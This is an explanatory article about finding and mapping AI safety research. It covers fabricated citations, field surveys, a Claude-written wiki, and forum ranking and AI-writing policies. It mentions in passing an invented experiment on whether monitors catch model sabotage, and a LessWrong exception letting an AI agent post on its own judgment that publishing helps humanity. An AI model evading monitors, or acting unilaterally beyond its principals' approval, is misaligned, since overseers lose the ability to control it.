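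Database checks will probably wrongly flag more real references as nonexistent in AI safety papers than in most others, because AI safety papers cite forum posts and company blogs that scholarly databases often lack. Of the 326 references İlter reviewed, 79 were blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar works. For such works, it is better to open the link and compare the title and author with the page. Database checks may also become less reliable over time. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only in other papers' reference lists.

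### What arXiv, conferences and journals require

Conferences have responded most firmly. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 one of the three, ACL, rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted, after software flagged references and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the works didn't exist. The authors have to resubmit through the normal process. Another, EMNLP, checks every reference with GPTZero's software and may bar an offending paper's authors from its 2026 and 2027 conferences. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, treats an invented reference as an ethics violation and rejects the paper without review.

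arXiv announced a one-year ban in May 2026 for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to the announcement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, every author is responsible for the entire paper, whoever or whatever wrote it. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", and CERN Courier (2026) gives two examples: citations to nonexistent papers, and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.

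Journals have done less. The Columbia team recommends that publishers check references automatically before peer review and screen the papers they have already published.

All these rules need people to confirm what the software flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked computing education papers and confirmed 30 fabrications among 464 suspicious references, or about one in 15. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts doubted that anyone could enforce arXiv's ban at scale. Gault (2026) reports that by October arXiv was limiting how many papers authors could submit, because submissions had doubled in two years and its moderators were struggling to keep up.

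## Maps of the AI safety field

A map of the field shows how papers fit together, including which lines of research exist, who works on each, and which ones people have abandoned. Search results leave this out, even when every paper listed is real and relevant.

One example is sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, usually with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. A search for either term returns plenty of papers. Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists 44 outputs on sparse coding and the main critiques of it, and estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work on it full time. One critique comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which got negative results with sparse autoencoders and gave them a lower priority. A newcomer choosing a first project would want to know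 about those results, but could easily read a dozen of the 44 outputs without learning of them.

Abandoned work is hard to find by searching, because people who drop an idea rarely write a paper about it. The survey has a "graveyard" of inactive efforts and a separate list of organisations that were active but had published no technical safety work that year. For most of these, the team asked the people involved whether it had missed anything. A language model that reads only public texts can't easily distinguish a project that has ended from one that is continuing without publishing.

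### One paper in several places

A piece of research can belong in several categories, so no single division of the field is correct. MONA, a training method meant to stop an AI from learning multi-step tricks for earning reward, appears three times in the 2025 survey. Arb Research listed the paper under using AI to solve alignment and under "mild optimisation", which means getting an AI to settle for a good enough result instead of maximising, and listed a post about MONA among Google DeepMind's outputs.

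The broadest categories overlap too. The 2025 edition separates black-box safety, which works on a model's behaviour, from white-box safety, which looks inside the model. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations as it runs, has an entry in both categories. A year earlier, the main split was between "control" and "understanding".

The best division depends on the reader. A funder may want the field divided by organisation, an engineer by method, and a newcomer by the problem each method is supposed to solve. The invented experiment on whether monitors still catch sabotage would go under "control" for someone designing safeguards, and under "situational awareness" for someone studying what models know about their circumstances. A good map can list it under both. The survey's team allows this, but a method that assigns every paper to exactly one group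 does not.

### Five clusters from 2022

Kirchner and colleagues tried to derive categories from the texts instead of defining them in advance. They collected about 54 million words but mapped only the two largest relevant sources, the Alignment Forum and arXiv. They thought this would cause little bias because people often cross-posted or announced blog posts and reports on the forum.

They first used SPECTER to turn each article's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. For forum posts, which often have no abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then plotted the articles using UMAP, a method that generally places articles with similar embeddings close together on a flat surface. They set UMAP to use 250 neighbours for each article, and found that the picture became unstable below 40.

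The clusters came from a separate method called k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats these two steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

S = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of article i, and m(i) is the centre of the cluster it belongs to. The smallest achievable S never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero once every article has its own cluster, so minimising S is not a useful way to choose k. Kirchner and colleagues plotted S against k and chose five, at the "elbow" of the curve, where adding more clusters starts to reduce S by less. They acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective.

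| Label | Articles | Subject | Most frequent author (articles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alignment | 567 | AI that acts in an environment, typically trained by reinforcement learning | S. Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal concepts for the field | S. Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | AI that turns an input into an output, such as a language model | J. Steinhardt (20) |
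| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | D. Kokotajlo (21) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | S. Armstrong (54) |

The sizes add up to 3,201, although the paper's own inventory has 2,845 articles from the two sources, so they are approximate.

The algorithm produced groups without names, so the researchers looked at who had written most in each group, chose labels, and checked the labels against the group's most common words. The appendix labels the "agent alignment" group "reinforcement learning" and the "tool alignment" group "language modeling". In 2022 it was reasonable to treat language models as the standard example of AI that doesn't act on its own, but by 2026 they routinely work as agents, so "language modeling" is no longer a good label for tool alignment.

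Different people dominate different clusters, which is the best evidence that the clusters reflect something real. SPECTER's input did not include the authors' names, yet the clusters mostly separate researchers who work on robots and games from those who write about decision theory. Stuart Armstrong is an exception, as he is among the five most frequent authors in four of the five clusters. The clusters also differ in how much they depend on a few people. The top five authors in alignment foundations wrote up to 45% of its articles, while the top five in governance wrote at most 18%.

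The number of subfields is much weaker evidence. K-means returns however many clusters the user specifies, so it would produce five even from articles spread evenly over every subject. The UMAP plot shows no clear gap between forum posts and arXiv papers. None of the five clusters is about interpretability, which is a top-level branch of the 2025 survey. The field changed between 2022 and 2025, but a larger k might also have given interpretability its own cluster in 2022.

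A cluster's size is the number of articles in it, so someone who posts a short idea every week adds more to it than a team that spends a year on one experiment. The alignment foundations cluster had the most articles, but it didn't necessarily have the most researchers or money.

How the team prepared the texts may also have affected the result. An arXiv abstract summarises a paper, while the opening paragraphs of a forum post may tell a story or reply to someone. If the embeddings partly captured this difference in style, k-means would tend to separate the two sources even when they covered the same subjects. The finding that theory appears mainly on the forum and applied work on arXiv is plausible for other reasons, but the clusters may exaggerate the split.

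### The classifier and its cutoff

The classifier that Kirchner and colleagues trained to find missing arXiv papers was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a paper's embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The positive examples were the 707 alignment papers they had collected by hand. The negative examples were 1,679 papers outside the collection that those papers cited. They trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

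The classifier's AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.75. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen alignment paper a higher score than a randomly chosen negative example. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1, so the classifier misranked about one pair in four. The test was fairly hard because the negative examples were papers that alignment researchers cite, which are often about nearby subjects. Some may have been alignment research that the team had overlooked, in which case the classifier was right to score them highly. The classifier also reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, a much easier test.

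An AUC measures how well a classifier ranks papers, but doesn't determine how many of the papers above a cutoff are relevant. The team chose a cutoff of 75% after looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and reading some of the papers. When they applied it to everything in arXiv's AI section, 4,621 papers passed, more than six times as many as they had collected by hand.

They did not report the filter's precision for those 4,621 papers, and it could be low. Suppose the section had 50,000 papers, 3,000 of them about alignment, and the cutoff let through half of the alignment papers and 6% of the others, which is compatible with an AUC of 0.75. The filter would then keep 1,500 relevant papers and 2,820 irrelevant ones, a precision of 35%. The true precision may be much higher, since most papers in the section are probably easier to reject than the ones in the test. Readers of the published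 dataset should still treat these papers as candidates.

The filter also changed the estimate of the field's growth. Before using it, Kirchner and colleagues had counted fewer than 20 articles in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022, an average rise of about 80% a year. Part of that rise reflects the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018. In this first count, the number of arXiv papers fell after 2019. Once the team added the papers that passed the filter, arXiv appeared to grow as fast as the forum. But arXiv's whole AI section was growing too, so a filter that wrongly let through a fixed share of it would also have produced a rising count.

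The team redrew the UMAP plot with the extra papers included to see whether they upset the clusters. The original five groups still occupied separate regions. However, the old articles kept their old cluster assignments, so this result doesn't show that k-means would have found the same five groups in the enlarged collection.

The team planned to publish regular updates to its analysis. The dataset has outlasted the clusters because the developers of the AISafety.info chatbot maintained an updated version of it.

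### A yearly survey with a model in the pipeline

The Shallow Review covers technical research from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. It leaves out policy, misuse and most work on restraining AI capabilities, so it has no equivalent of the 2022 governance cluster. The team calls it shallow because its members are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

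The entries describe around 70 research agendas. An agenda can be a set of papers with similar methods or aims, or a group of people who follow the same leaders. Many entries give a theory of change (how the work is supposed to make AI safer), some of the people involved, funders, critiques, a rough number of full-time researchers and the year's outputs. The team also guessed how hard each agenda assumes alignment will be. Some agendas only make sense if AI systems are fairly easy to align, while others are meant to prepare for systems that deceive their developers.

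The team searched arXiv titles and abstracts for "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". It also collected all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts about AI, and links from newsletters, conferences and a year of Twitter. A broader search for "alignment" alone returned papers on aligning DNA sequences, which the team had to filter out.

After collecting about 300 links by hand, the team built software to handle the rest. A language model extracted details such as titles, discarded links that seemed irrelevant, and suggested an agenda for each remaining link. The team gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

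The model's filtering and sorting still had "systematic omissions", according to *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website. The team went back and read everything that a cautious version of the filter had kept, reclassified links and papers, and added many links by hand. The page gives the number of candidates as "2000+" in one place and 3,300 in another, and the number included in the survey as about 700 or about 800. The team therefore kept between a fifth and two fifths of what it collected.

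The team published no estimate of how many relevant papers the model dropped. But the code and all 3,300 candidates are public, so an outsider could sample the rejected papers and estimate the filter's recall.

Models were worse at creating categories than at sorting papers into them. The team tried automatic clustering, and also asked a model to revise the previous year's taxonomy to fit the new papers. The team judged neither result very good, so people drew up the taxonomy instead, splitting and merging agendas as they wrote the entries.

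One likely reason is that an agenda is defined partly by its researchers' purposes and collaborations. Two teams may share a method but not a purpose, or the reverse, and abstracts often don't explain the purpose. Kirchner and colleagues similarly warned, about their own clusters, that articles with similar text need not share a method or an agenda. A model given data on who worked with whom might do better, and late-2026 models might do better even without it. The Shallow Review's 70 agendas would make a useful test, since people have already sorted the papers.

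Ten friends of the team who work in AI safety reviewed the roughly 80-page draft. The team then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts closest to their expertise.

### Invented titles in a reviewed map

Several errors remained after all this checking. Soon after publication, someone from AE Studio, a company with a small alignment research team, commented on the entry about its work. The entry listed three outputs with links to real papers but titles that did not exist. One was "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions". The title sounds plausible because AE Studio looks for methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make an AI both safer and more capable.

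The entry also cited a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". No such critique seems to have existed, and its web address contained the words "example-critique", which suggests that a model had filled in a template. The commenter concluded that reviewers had missed a model's output, and wasn't sure how many other entries had the same problem.

In reply to a different question, the team wrote that people had written the whole review and that its methods section explained how the team had used language models. The two accounts are compatible, because people can write every description while a model extracts the titles and formats the lists, and these errors were in the lists.

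The team corrected the entry, and by July 2026 it had the three real titles the commenter had supplied and no critiques. Other mistakes remained in that version. Under synthetic data, a paper on "inoculation prompting" (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) has Said Boulite as first author, but the survey lists Nevan Wichers for the same title elsewhere. The synthetic data entry also lists Haotian Jiang for "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models", but elsewhere the survey lists Jiaxin Wen for what appears to be the same work. Wichers and Wen are probably the correct names, because the entry includes both in its list of people who work on synthetic data.

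A check for dead links would have caught the invented critique but none of the three invented titles. Software could have caught those by comparing each title with the page it linked to. A person checking 50 of the roughly 800 links at random would have had only about an 18% chance of including at least one of the three. But all the outputs in AE Studio's entry had invented titles, so checking one output from each of the 70 agendas would certainly have revealed the problem. When a model processes a map entry by entry, its errors are likely to cluster in particular entries, so a sample should include at least one output from every entry.

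### An encyclopedia written by Claude

Ozzie Gooen, founder of the small nonprofit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), left far more of the work to a model. Claude wrote his entire Longterm Wiki, which covers AI risk and related subjects, through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *About This Wiki* describes the site as a tool to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go. The wiki had about 550 pages, including profiles of people and organisations, explanations of risks, and about 80 models of how one development might lead to another.

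Gooen reported that a basic page cost $3 to $6 and a nicer one perhaps $10 to $30, so 550 basic pages would cost at most $3,300. He could also add a page on request, which is harder for a team that spends two hours on each entry.

Software graded each substantive page from 0 to 10 on focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and actionability (whether reading the page could change readers' decisions), then combined the grades into a quality score out of 100. The page on deceptive alignment scored 75, and the page on government AI safety institutes scored 69.

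Only one of the six grades, rigour, is directly about evidence. If all six counted equally, a page with 2 for rigour and 8 for everything else would score 70, slightly more than the page on safety institutes. The wiki's rules also barred contributors from setting scores by hand. This kept authors from inflating the scores of their own pages, but it also meant that an expert who knew a page was wrong couldn't lower its score directly.

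The wiki had more than 20 automatic checks. The documented ones looked for broken code, badly formatted symbols, links to missing entries and manually set scores. Such checks help keep a large site working, but none of these compared a sentence with its source.

Gooen called the wiki early and experimental, and warned that any percentage or grade without a citation might well be Claude's guess. He gave this warning in a forum post, so someone who reached a page through a search engine could easily miss it. He also suggested reading the wiki through another language model, which might repeat a figure such as "70%" without mentioning that it had no citation.

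Model-written maps have the same problem with categories as other maps. Longterm Wiki, for example, has separate, linked entries for scheming and deceptive alignment, although the two terms overlap. Each entry has a permanent number, and links point to that number instead of the page's address, so they keep working when somebody moves a page. This is useful because researchers reorganise the field's concepts so often.

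Nobody has actively maintained the wiki since May 2026. In June, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI would have no full-time staff and develop no new software. He had felt constrained by computing budgets and become more concerned that advanced AI might arrive soon.

His announcement doesn't mention the wiki, either among the projects that will keep running or among those he is closing, but his departure is the most likely reason that work on it stopped. He had described it as something between an official wiki and a personal project, and for the previous year he had been QURI's main full-time worker. The wiki was planned to take two person-years of work. Gooen and QURI had also built the Shallow Review's website, so two of the three maps relied on the same very small organisation.

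### What each map covers and costs

| | Kirchner and colleagues | Arb Research | Longterm Wiki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Forum posts and arXiv papers up to 2022 | About 70 technical agendas in 2025 | About 550 pages, including people, policy and organisations |
| Who made the categories | An algorithm, with people choosing the number and names | People, after automatic methods failed | Claude, under Gooen's direction |
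| Main source of error | Irrelevant papers that passed the filter | Papers the model missed, and wrong titles and authors | Claims and estimates without a source |
| Cost | Code on ordinary computers, plus collecting the texts | About two hours of work per entry, plus collection and review | $3 to $30 per page, plus supervision |
| Upkeep | Dataset updated, clusters apparently not | New edition each year | None since May 2026 |

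The three maps don't make a fair comparison, because they cover different subjects in different years and their makers had different models. Nobody has measured their error rates in the same way, and the only errors on record are those that a reader happened to notice. The Shallow Review has the most known mistakes partly because hundreds of the people it describes could read it and complain.

Of the three, the Shallow Review is still the best starting point for learning what a research community is doing, because it is recent, people chose its categories, and experts have read it. The 2022 clusters are now mainly useful as a historical record and as a method to repeat with better embeddings. The wiki covers organisations and policy that the other two omit, but readers need to check its claims against the sources.

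### How quickly a map goes out of date

The Shallow Review estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. The number of links in the survey rose much faster, from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Growth alone would have brought the 2025 total to about 360. The other 440 links reflect a wider search, and the review acknowledges that its team "looked harder". The three totals therefore greatly overstate the field's growth.

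Even 20% a year adds up. If the stock of research grows at that rate, the share that a map of age t years can't include is

1 − 1.2⁻ᵗ

This is 17% after one year and 42% after three. For the 2022 collection, it would be about 58% by the end of 2026. A reader can find missing papers by searching for recent ones, but missing categories are a bigger problem. The 2025 survey needed new sections on character training, written specifications for model behaviour, and systems with several AI agents. A reader with only an older map might not think to search for these topics.

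Existing entries also become outdated when organisations change direction, critics publish replies, or people move, as Gooen did. Adding new papers doesn't fix this, so somebody has to recheck entries that seem finished. The Shallow Review states that its taxonomy is specific to 2025 and will need changes in later years.

### Newer maps and continuous updates

The survey's website lists 18 other maps and guides, including cards on organisations, reviews of funders, reading lists for self-study and academic surveys. New ones keep appearing, such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026. It begins with assessing risks, then turns to developing trustworthy systems. It divides development, in the order a developer would do the work, into specifying what a system is for, building it, and verifying that it works as specified. It also groups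 research priorities by policy area, which suits officials better than researchers looking for others who work on the same method. The LessWrong project in which Claude read AI safety papers is another kind of map, though it has the gaps that come from following citations.

The Shallow Review's team told a reader who offered to help with future versions that it was thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual". The team expects that the field will eventually be too large for people to map by hand in as much detail as the review does, even with help from language models.

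The flow of new work is still manageable. The 3,300 candidates in the 2025 survey come to about 63 a week. Screening them would take just over an hour and a half a week, at the 89 seconds per paper that people take in a systematic review. About 15 a week would then need adding to the map. If the flow grows by 20% a year, it will double in just under four years, although AI-written papers could make it grow faster.

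Reviewing old entries takes more time. At two hours each, reviewing 70 agendas once a year takes 140 hours, but reviewing them every month would take 1,680 hours a year, roughly a full-time job. The maintainers of a continuous map would therefore probably need to review entries at different intervals. A model could check for signs that an agenda has changed, such as a new critique or several months without papers, and send the entry to a person who knows the subject. Software could copy titles and authors directly from the linked pages so that no model rewrites them. Each entry could also show the date when a person last checked it.

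Maintaining a map costs little in computing, but it needs an editor whose job includes the map from year to year and who can hand it over before leaving. A funder who wants the map kept up to date should therefore pay for several years of the editor's time and ask who will take over.

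## How research forums admit and recommend posts

Even a good map of the field leaves out last week's posts, so readers who want new work depend mostly on what a forum shows them. Moderators, sometimes with the help of software, decide whether to publish each post, and a ranking system then determines who sees it. Moderators check each post against a minimum standard, often without knowing anything about its author. The ranking system chooses among thousands of posts that have met that standard, and the best choice varies from reader to reader.

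### Ranking by votes and age

LessWrong's "Latest" list ranks posts with a formula from Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers:

score = karma / (age + b)ᵃ

Karma is a post's total from readers' votes, and the constants a and b determine how fast the post falls in the ranking. If a = 1.5 and b = 2 hours, for example, a week-old post with 200 karma ranks level with a day-old post with 12, and a year-old post would need about 74,000 karma to rank as high.

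The LessWrong team says in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* that it likes the formula's simplicity, because people know what effect their votes will have. Everyone also sees roughly the same list, so authors can assume that their colleagues have at least noticed the same titles. But the team thought it extremely unlikely that the most important posts for a newcomer were all from the past week or two. The formula also encourages people to keep discussing whatever is newest.

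Specialised research is also at a disadvantage because a proof that matters to thirty researchers can't collect as many votes as an essay that everyone can follow, however much those thirty value it. LessWrong lets users raise or lower the karma of posts on particular topics, which helps those who do so. The default settings boost posts about rationality and how the world works, so an AI safety post needs more karma than a rationality post to reach the same position. The team added this boost when AI posts seemed likely to take over the front page.

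### The Recombee trial

In April 2024, LessWrong began testing a recommender system from Recombee, a company that sells recommendations as a service. The developers didn't have to build their own system, but they also didn't know which algorithms Recombee used to choose posts. They sent Recombee data on which posts each reader clicked on, which ones they read (measured by whether they scrolled down to the comments), and how they voted.

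In a comment, *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, one of the developers reports that a randomly assigned test group had a clickthrough rate 20–30% higher than the control group. On closer inspection, the algorithm had achieved this by showing people the most clickbaity posts, such as "If you weren't such an idiot...", and the developer concluded that it was "good at the stated objective but not my actual objective". The gain was also small in absolute terms. The same developer later put the clickthrough rate for most kinds of recommended post at about 4%, and at that rate a 25% increase is one extra click for every 100 posts displayed.

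Two changes fixed most of the problem. The system had kept showing readers the top of its list, where the worst clickbait was, so the developer made the recommendations rotate. The team also imposed quotas by age:

| Age of post | Share of recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Over a year | 50% |
| 30 days to a year | 30% |
| Under 30 days | 20% |

Without the quotas, the system had strongly favoured recent posts, probably because it had learned from people who mostly read and voted on them. The changes, especially the quotas, lowered the clickthrough rate, but the developer thought this was obviously better than letting the site drift towards clickbait.

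The team then made a mixed list the default for logged-in users. Half of it comes from the Latest list and half from the recommender, so about a quarter of the posts are more than a year old. The team first called this list "Recommended" but renamed it "Enriched" to make clear that half the posts were the regular ones, according to an update to *LW Frontpage Experiments!*. A small icon marks the recommended posts.

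Quotas by age reduce clickbait only indirectly, since many old posts are clickbait too. They probably help by preventing a few very clickable posts from filling everyone's list. The developer called the method crude and, based on personal impressions, rated the results 7 out of 10 for quality and 6 out of 10 for personalisation. The team published no measurement of whether readers found the new selection more useful.

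### Why votes did not repair the signal

Votes may not correct for clickbait titles, even though someone who falls for one can vote the post down afterwards. Suppose a forum shows a provocative post and a technical post to 1,000 people each, and 5% of the people who open either post vote for it. Whichever post more people open will then get more upvotes.

| | Provocative post | Technical post |
| --- | --- | --- |
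| People who open it | 80 | 40 |
| Readers who find it useful | 8 | 20 |
| Upvotes | 4 | 2 |

The technical post is useful to more people than the provocative one but gets half as many votes, because fewer people open it. It would get more votes than the provocative post only if its readers voted at more than twice the rate of the other post's readers.

On LessWrong, people seemed to vote on clickbait at least as much as on other posts. Votes were also rare, especially on old posts, so the recommender had the least evidence about the posts the quotas were meant to bring back. The developer wasn't sure whether people valued old posts less or just saw less point in voting on them. The team ended up judging the system partly by clickthrough rate and partly by looking through the recommendations to see if they seemed good.

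One commenter suggested rewarding posts that people had read before returning to the site a week, a month or a quarter later. A catchy title is less likely to earn that reward. But a regular reader may open fifty posts in a month, and the return visit doesn't show which of them led to it. Other readers wanted a way to mark titles they had seen and decided not to open. The system could not easily distinguish these from titles they hadn't noticed.

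Readers who are recommended an old post may also miss later corrections in its comments. LessWrong's earliest posts had no threaded replies, so the site shows their comments oldest first to keep the conversations readable. A comment reporting a failed replication ten years later may therefore be at the very bottom. A commenter proposed using a cheap language model to find comments that update a post, and showing those first. This would help human readers find refutations, which are also easy to miss when summarising a post.

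### LessWrong's feed

In May 2025, Ruby (2025), a member of the LessWrong team, announced a social-media-style feed. It mixes posts with comments, short "quick takes" and items the reader has bookmarked or left unfinished. After testing the feed, LessWrong added it to the front page for everyone. The feed is separate from the lists of posts, including Enriched.

Ruby wrote in *LessWrong Feed* that most feeds train people to give up on anything that takes effort. The LessWrong feed was meant to tell readers how it chose items, let them change the weights and lead them to long posts. Ruby wanted to measure how much reading started from the feed, rather than how long people scrolled. Another idea was to ask readers occasionally whether they regretted the time they spent on it. Their answers would reflect what they value better than clicks do, although people who dislike the feed may leave before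 being asked.

The feed's suggested posts still came from the opaque engine behind the Enriched list, so its transparency didn't cover how it chose older research. Ruby was working on a clearer scoring method but suspected that opaque machine learning might work better in the long term. Readers could adjust the weights, but Ruby noted that very few people change their settings, so the defaults matter most.

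Some readers missed the old stream of recent comments, one of them because a reply to a fresh comment was likely to get an answer. Another reader already spent more time on LessWrong than they thought they should and wasn't persuaded that this feed would be good for them. For a researcher, the Latest list is still the easiest way to follow new posts, and Enriched is better for discovering older ones. Neither replaces a search, because both leave out most of the archive.

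### Hand-picked posts, newsletters and AI digests

The EA Forum tried a simpler recommender than LessWrong's. At the bottom of a post, it suggested other posts on the same topics that had high karma and upvotes from the same people. The team also tried recommendations at the side of the page but removed them because few people used them and some found them distracting.

In 2026 the EA Forum introduced *the featured page*, an alternative front page for which moderators choose posts. The moderator who runs it expected moderators to add about six posts a week. Nearly all posts with more than 100 karma, about two a week, also qualify. This is meant to correct for moderators' biases and blind spots. A featured post must be engaging, clear and honest, and must be able to change how someone trying to do the most good would use their money or career. Job adverts, announcements and most posts about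 the community don't qualify.

One reason for the page was an expected wave of poor posts, many of them AI-written. The moderator argued that picking the best posts takes less work than removing both the worst and the mediocre. Another reason was that some of the decision-makers authors hope to influence wanted fewer, better posts. A critic replied that the page would give popular posts even more readers and hide valuable ones with few votes. Another reader pointed out that it might be harder for posts to reach 100 karma once they no longer appear on the default page. If so, the safeguard against moderators' biases would weaken as more people used the page. The criteria also suit funders better than engineers, who may need a small technical result that changes nobody's priorities.

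Newsletters work similarly. An editor reads widely, chooses a few items and often summarises them. Examples include the Alignment Newsletter and the EA Forum's digest. Subscribers all get the same selection and can learn over time what the editor often misses. But one editor can't make separate selections for an interpretability researcher and a policy adviser, and the newsletter depends on that editor continuing to produce it.

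An AI digest can be personal: the reader describes their work, and a language model goes through the new posts and returns a short list with summaries. When the Recombee trial began, some of the LessWrong team wanted to try asking a model for recommendations based on a reader's history, but thought it might be too expensive. Cost is a much smaller obstacle now. The main advantage over Recombee's approach is that readers can say what they need, so the system doesn't have to infer it from clicks. The engineer in the invented example could write "I am about to tell a model that a monitor is watching it" and get the post on monitor awareness without having clicked on anything similar.

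A digest can only choose from the posts it receives, though. A reader of the EA Forum noticed that the site's RSS feed, which lets other software read its posts, carried the ordinary list and not the featured one. A digest built on that feed would miss the moderators' choices unless it collected them separately. A digest's summaries can also overstate findings, and a reader who describes only their current interests won't hear about anything else. Asking for one or two items from outside those interests each week would partly solve this, as would occasionally looking through the titles the model left out. There seems to be no published trial that compares AI digests with newsletters or forum recommendations.

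### The rise in AI-written submissions

Moderators can no longer assume that a long post took its author some time, because a language model can write one in a minute. People still need several minutes to read it, and perhaps much longer to find out that it contains nothing new.

A daily reader of the EA Forum describes the effect of AI-generated posts in *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*. The page of new posts lists perhaps 15 to 20 a day, most of them by new users and with a single upvote. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but long, complicated posts from new accounts were usually entirely AI-generated, and even reading the titles was tiring. If others react the same way, genuine newcomers will lose the readers who might have given their posts a first vote.

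In mid-2025, a LessWrong moderator reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's count put the average closer to eight a day, up from less than one. Chatbots seem to have caused some of this increase. A commenter spent 20 minutes asking several of them, including Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, where to publish such material, and every answer included LessWrong. This quick, informal test suggests that the number of submissions depends more on what chatbots recommend than on LessWrong's own readers.

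By early 2026 the same moderator was seeing fewer of these posts and more that looked like real machine learning. A typical author had spent months running interpretability experiments with ChatGPT and used the right vocabulary, but didn't explain why the results should matter. The moderators disagreed about a couple of the newer posts. Such posts take much more work to reject than claims about an awakened chatbot, because a moderator may have to understand the experiment first.

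LessWrong publishes the posts it rejects. *Rejected Content Section* explains that this lets outsiders catch the moderators' mistakes, and adds that the moderators often disagree with each other. An outsider could read a random sample of the rejected posts to estimate how many good ones the moderators reject, just as reviewers can check the papers a literature search excluded.

### LessWrong's rules of 2025 and 2026

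The March 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* banned first-time authors from using any AI-written text. Established users could use it if they added significant value, checked every claim, vouched for the result and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They could include unedited AI text in a labelled, collapsed section if the post made sense without it.

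The rules also barred AI agents from posting unless a human collaborator had put in real effort and vouched for the result. The one exception was for an agent that had information that wasn't widely known and believed, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

A year later, the team admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which it had enforced fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. In March 2026, it announced replacement rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put AI text in a visibly distinct block that names the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person edited, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. The rule doesn't cover light AI editing or code. Authors can also use facts and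 arguments they found with a model's help if they put them in their own words.

Software now automatically rejects posts from established users as well as new ones if the text outside the AI blocks scores too high on an AI detector. The team also announced that it would lower the rejection threshold, and warned new users that a post consisting mostly of AI blocks was unlikely to be approved.

The team's main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. An author who is asked why they are confident about a claim should be able to explain, and not having written the sentence themselves isn't a good answer. AI editing can cause the same problem by adding qualifiers or swapping words in ways that change the meaning without the author noticing. This matters in AI safety because many arguments there depend on exactly how confident the author is.

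Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. As he read the rules, he would have had to label several of his popular posts as AI text, which readers might take to mean "slop". He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere, and suggested rating each post as a whole on a scale of AI involvement. Moderators replied that cleaning up dictation was fine if the editing was light, and that none of the posts he listed would have triggered the detector.

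Nanda also offered to state that he stood by a post as if he had written every word. A moderator didn't trust most people to judge correctly whether they could say this, and had seen established users get it wrong too. Another commenter's experience supports the moderator's doubt. They had dictated much of a long series of posts for Claude to clean up, and at first noticed no loss of quality. When they reread the drafts later, they found them "basically useless", mainly because the dictation hadn't been detailed enough, and began rewriting everything by hand.

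One moderator wanted stricter rules and thought AI blocks should look more like quotations. Another critic thought the rules already went too far, because people who produced good alignment research with AI would have to overcome readers' prejudice as well as do the research. This objection will become stronger as models do more of the field's work. The moderators answered that anyone who looked at the rejected posts would see how much worse the site would be without labels. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, proposes a different rule for LessWrong: a person must improve AI text before posting it, unless it is an example of model output. That rule is closer to what readers care about, but a moderator can't easily tell how much someone has improved a draft without seeing the original.

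### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum first relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. Tremlett and Francis (2026) introduced that rule in May in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* and described it as a middle way between banning AI text and leaving everything to votes. They rejected a ban because some authors find models very helpful and some readers don't mind AI text. They thought votes alone were inadequate because a post can look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

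Disclosure failed within two months. Some authors who had used AI for research added unnecessary notes, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. On 3 July the moderators replaced disclosure with automatic labels from Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Under the new version of *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, a post gets either no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. They don't label comments or quick takes, and authors can dispute a label.

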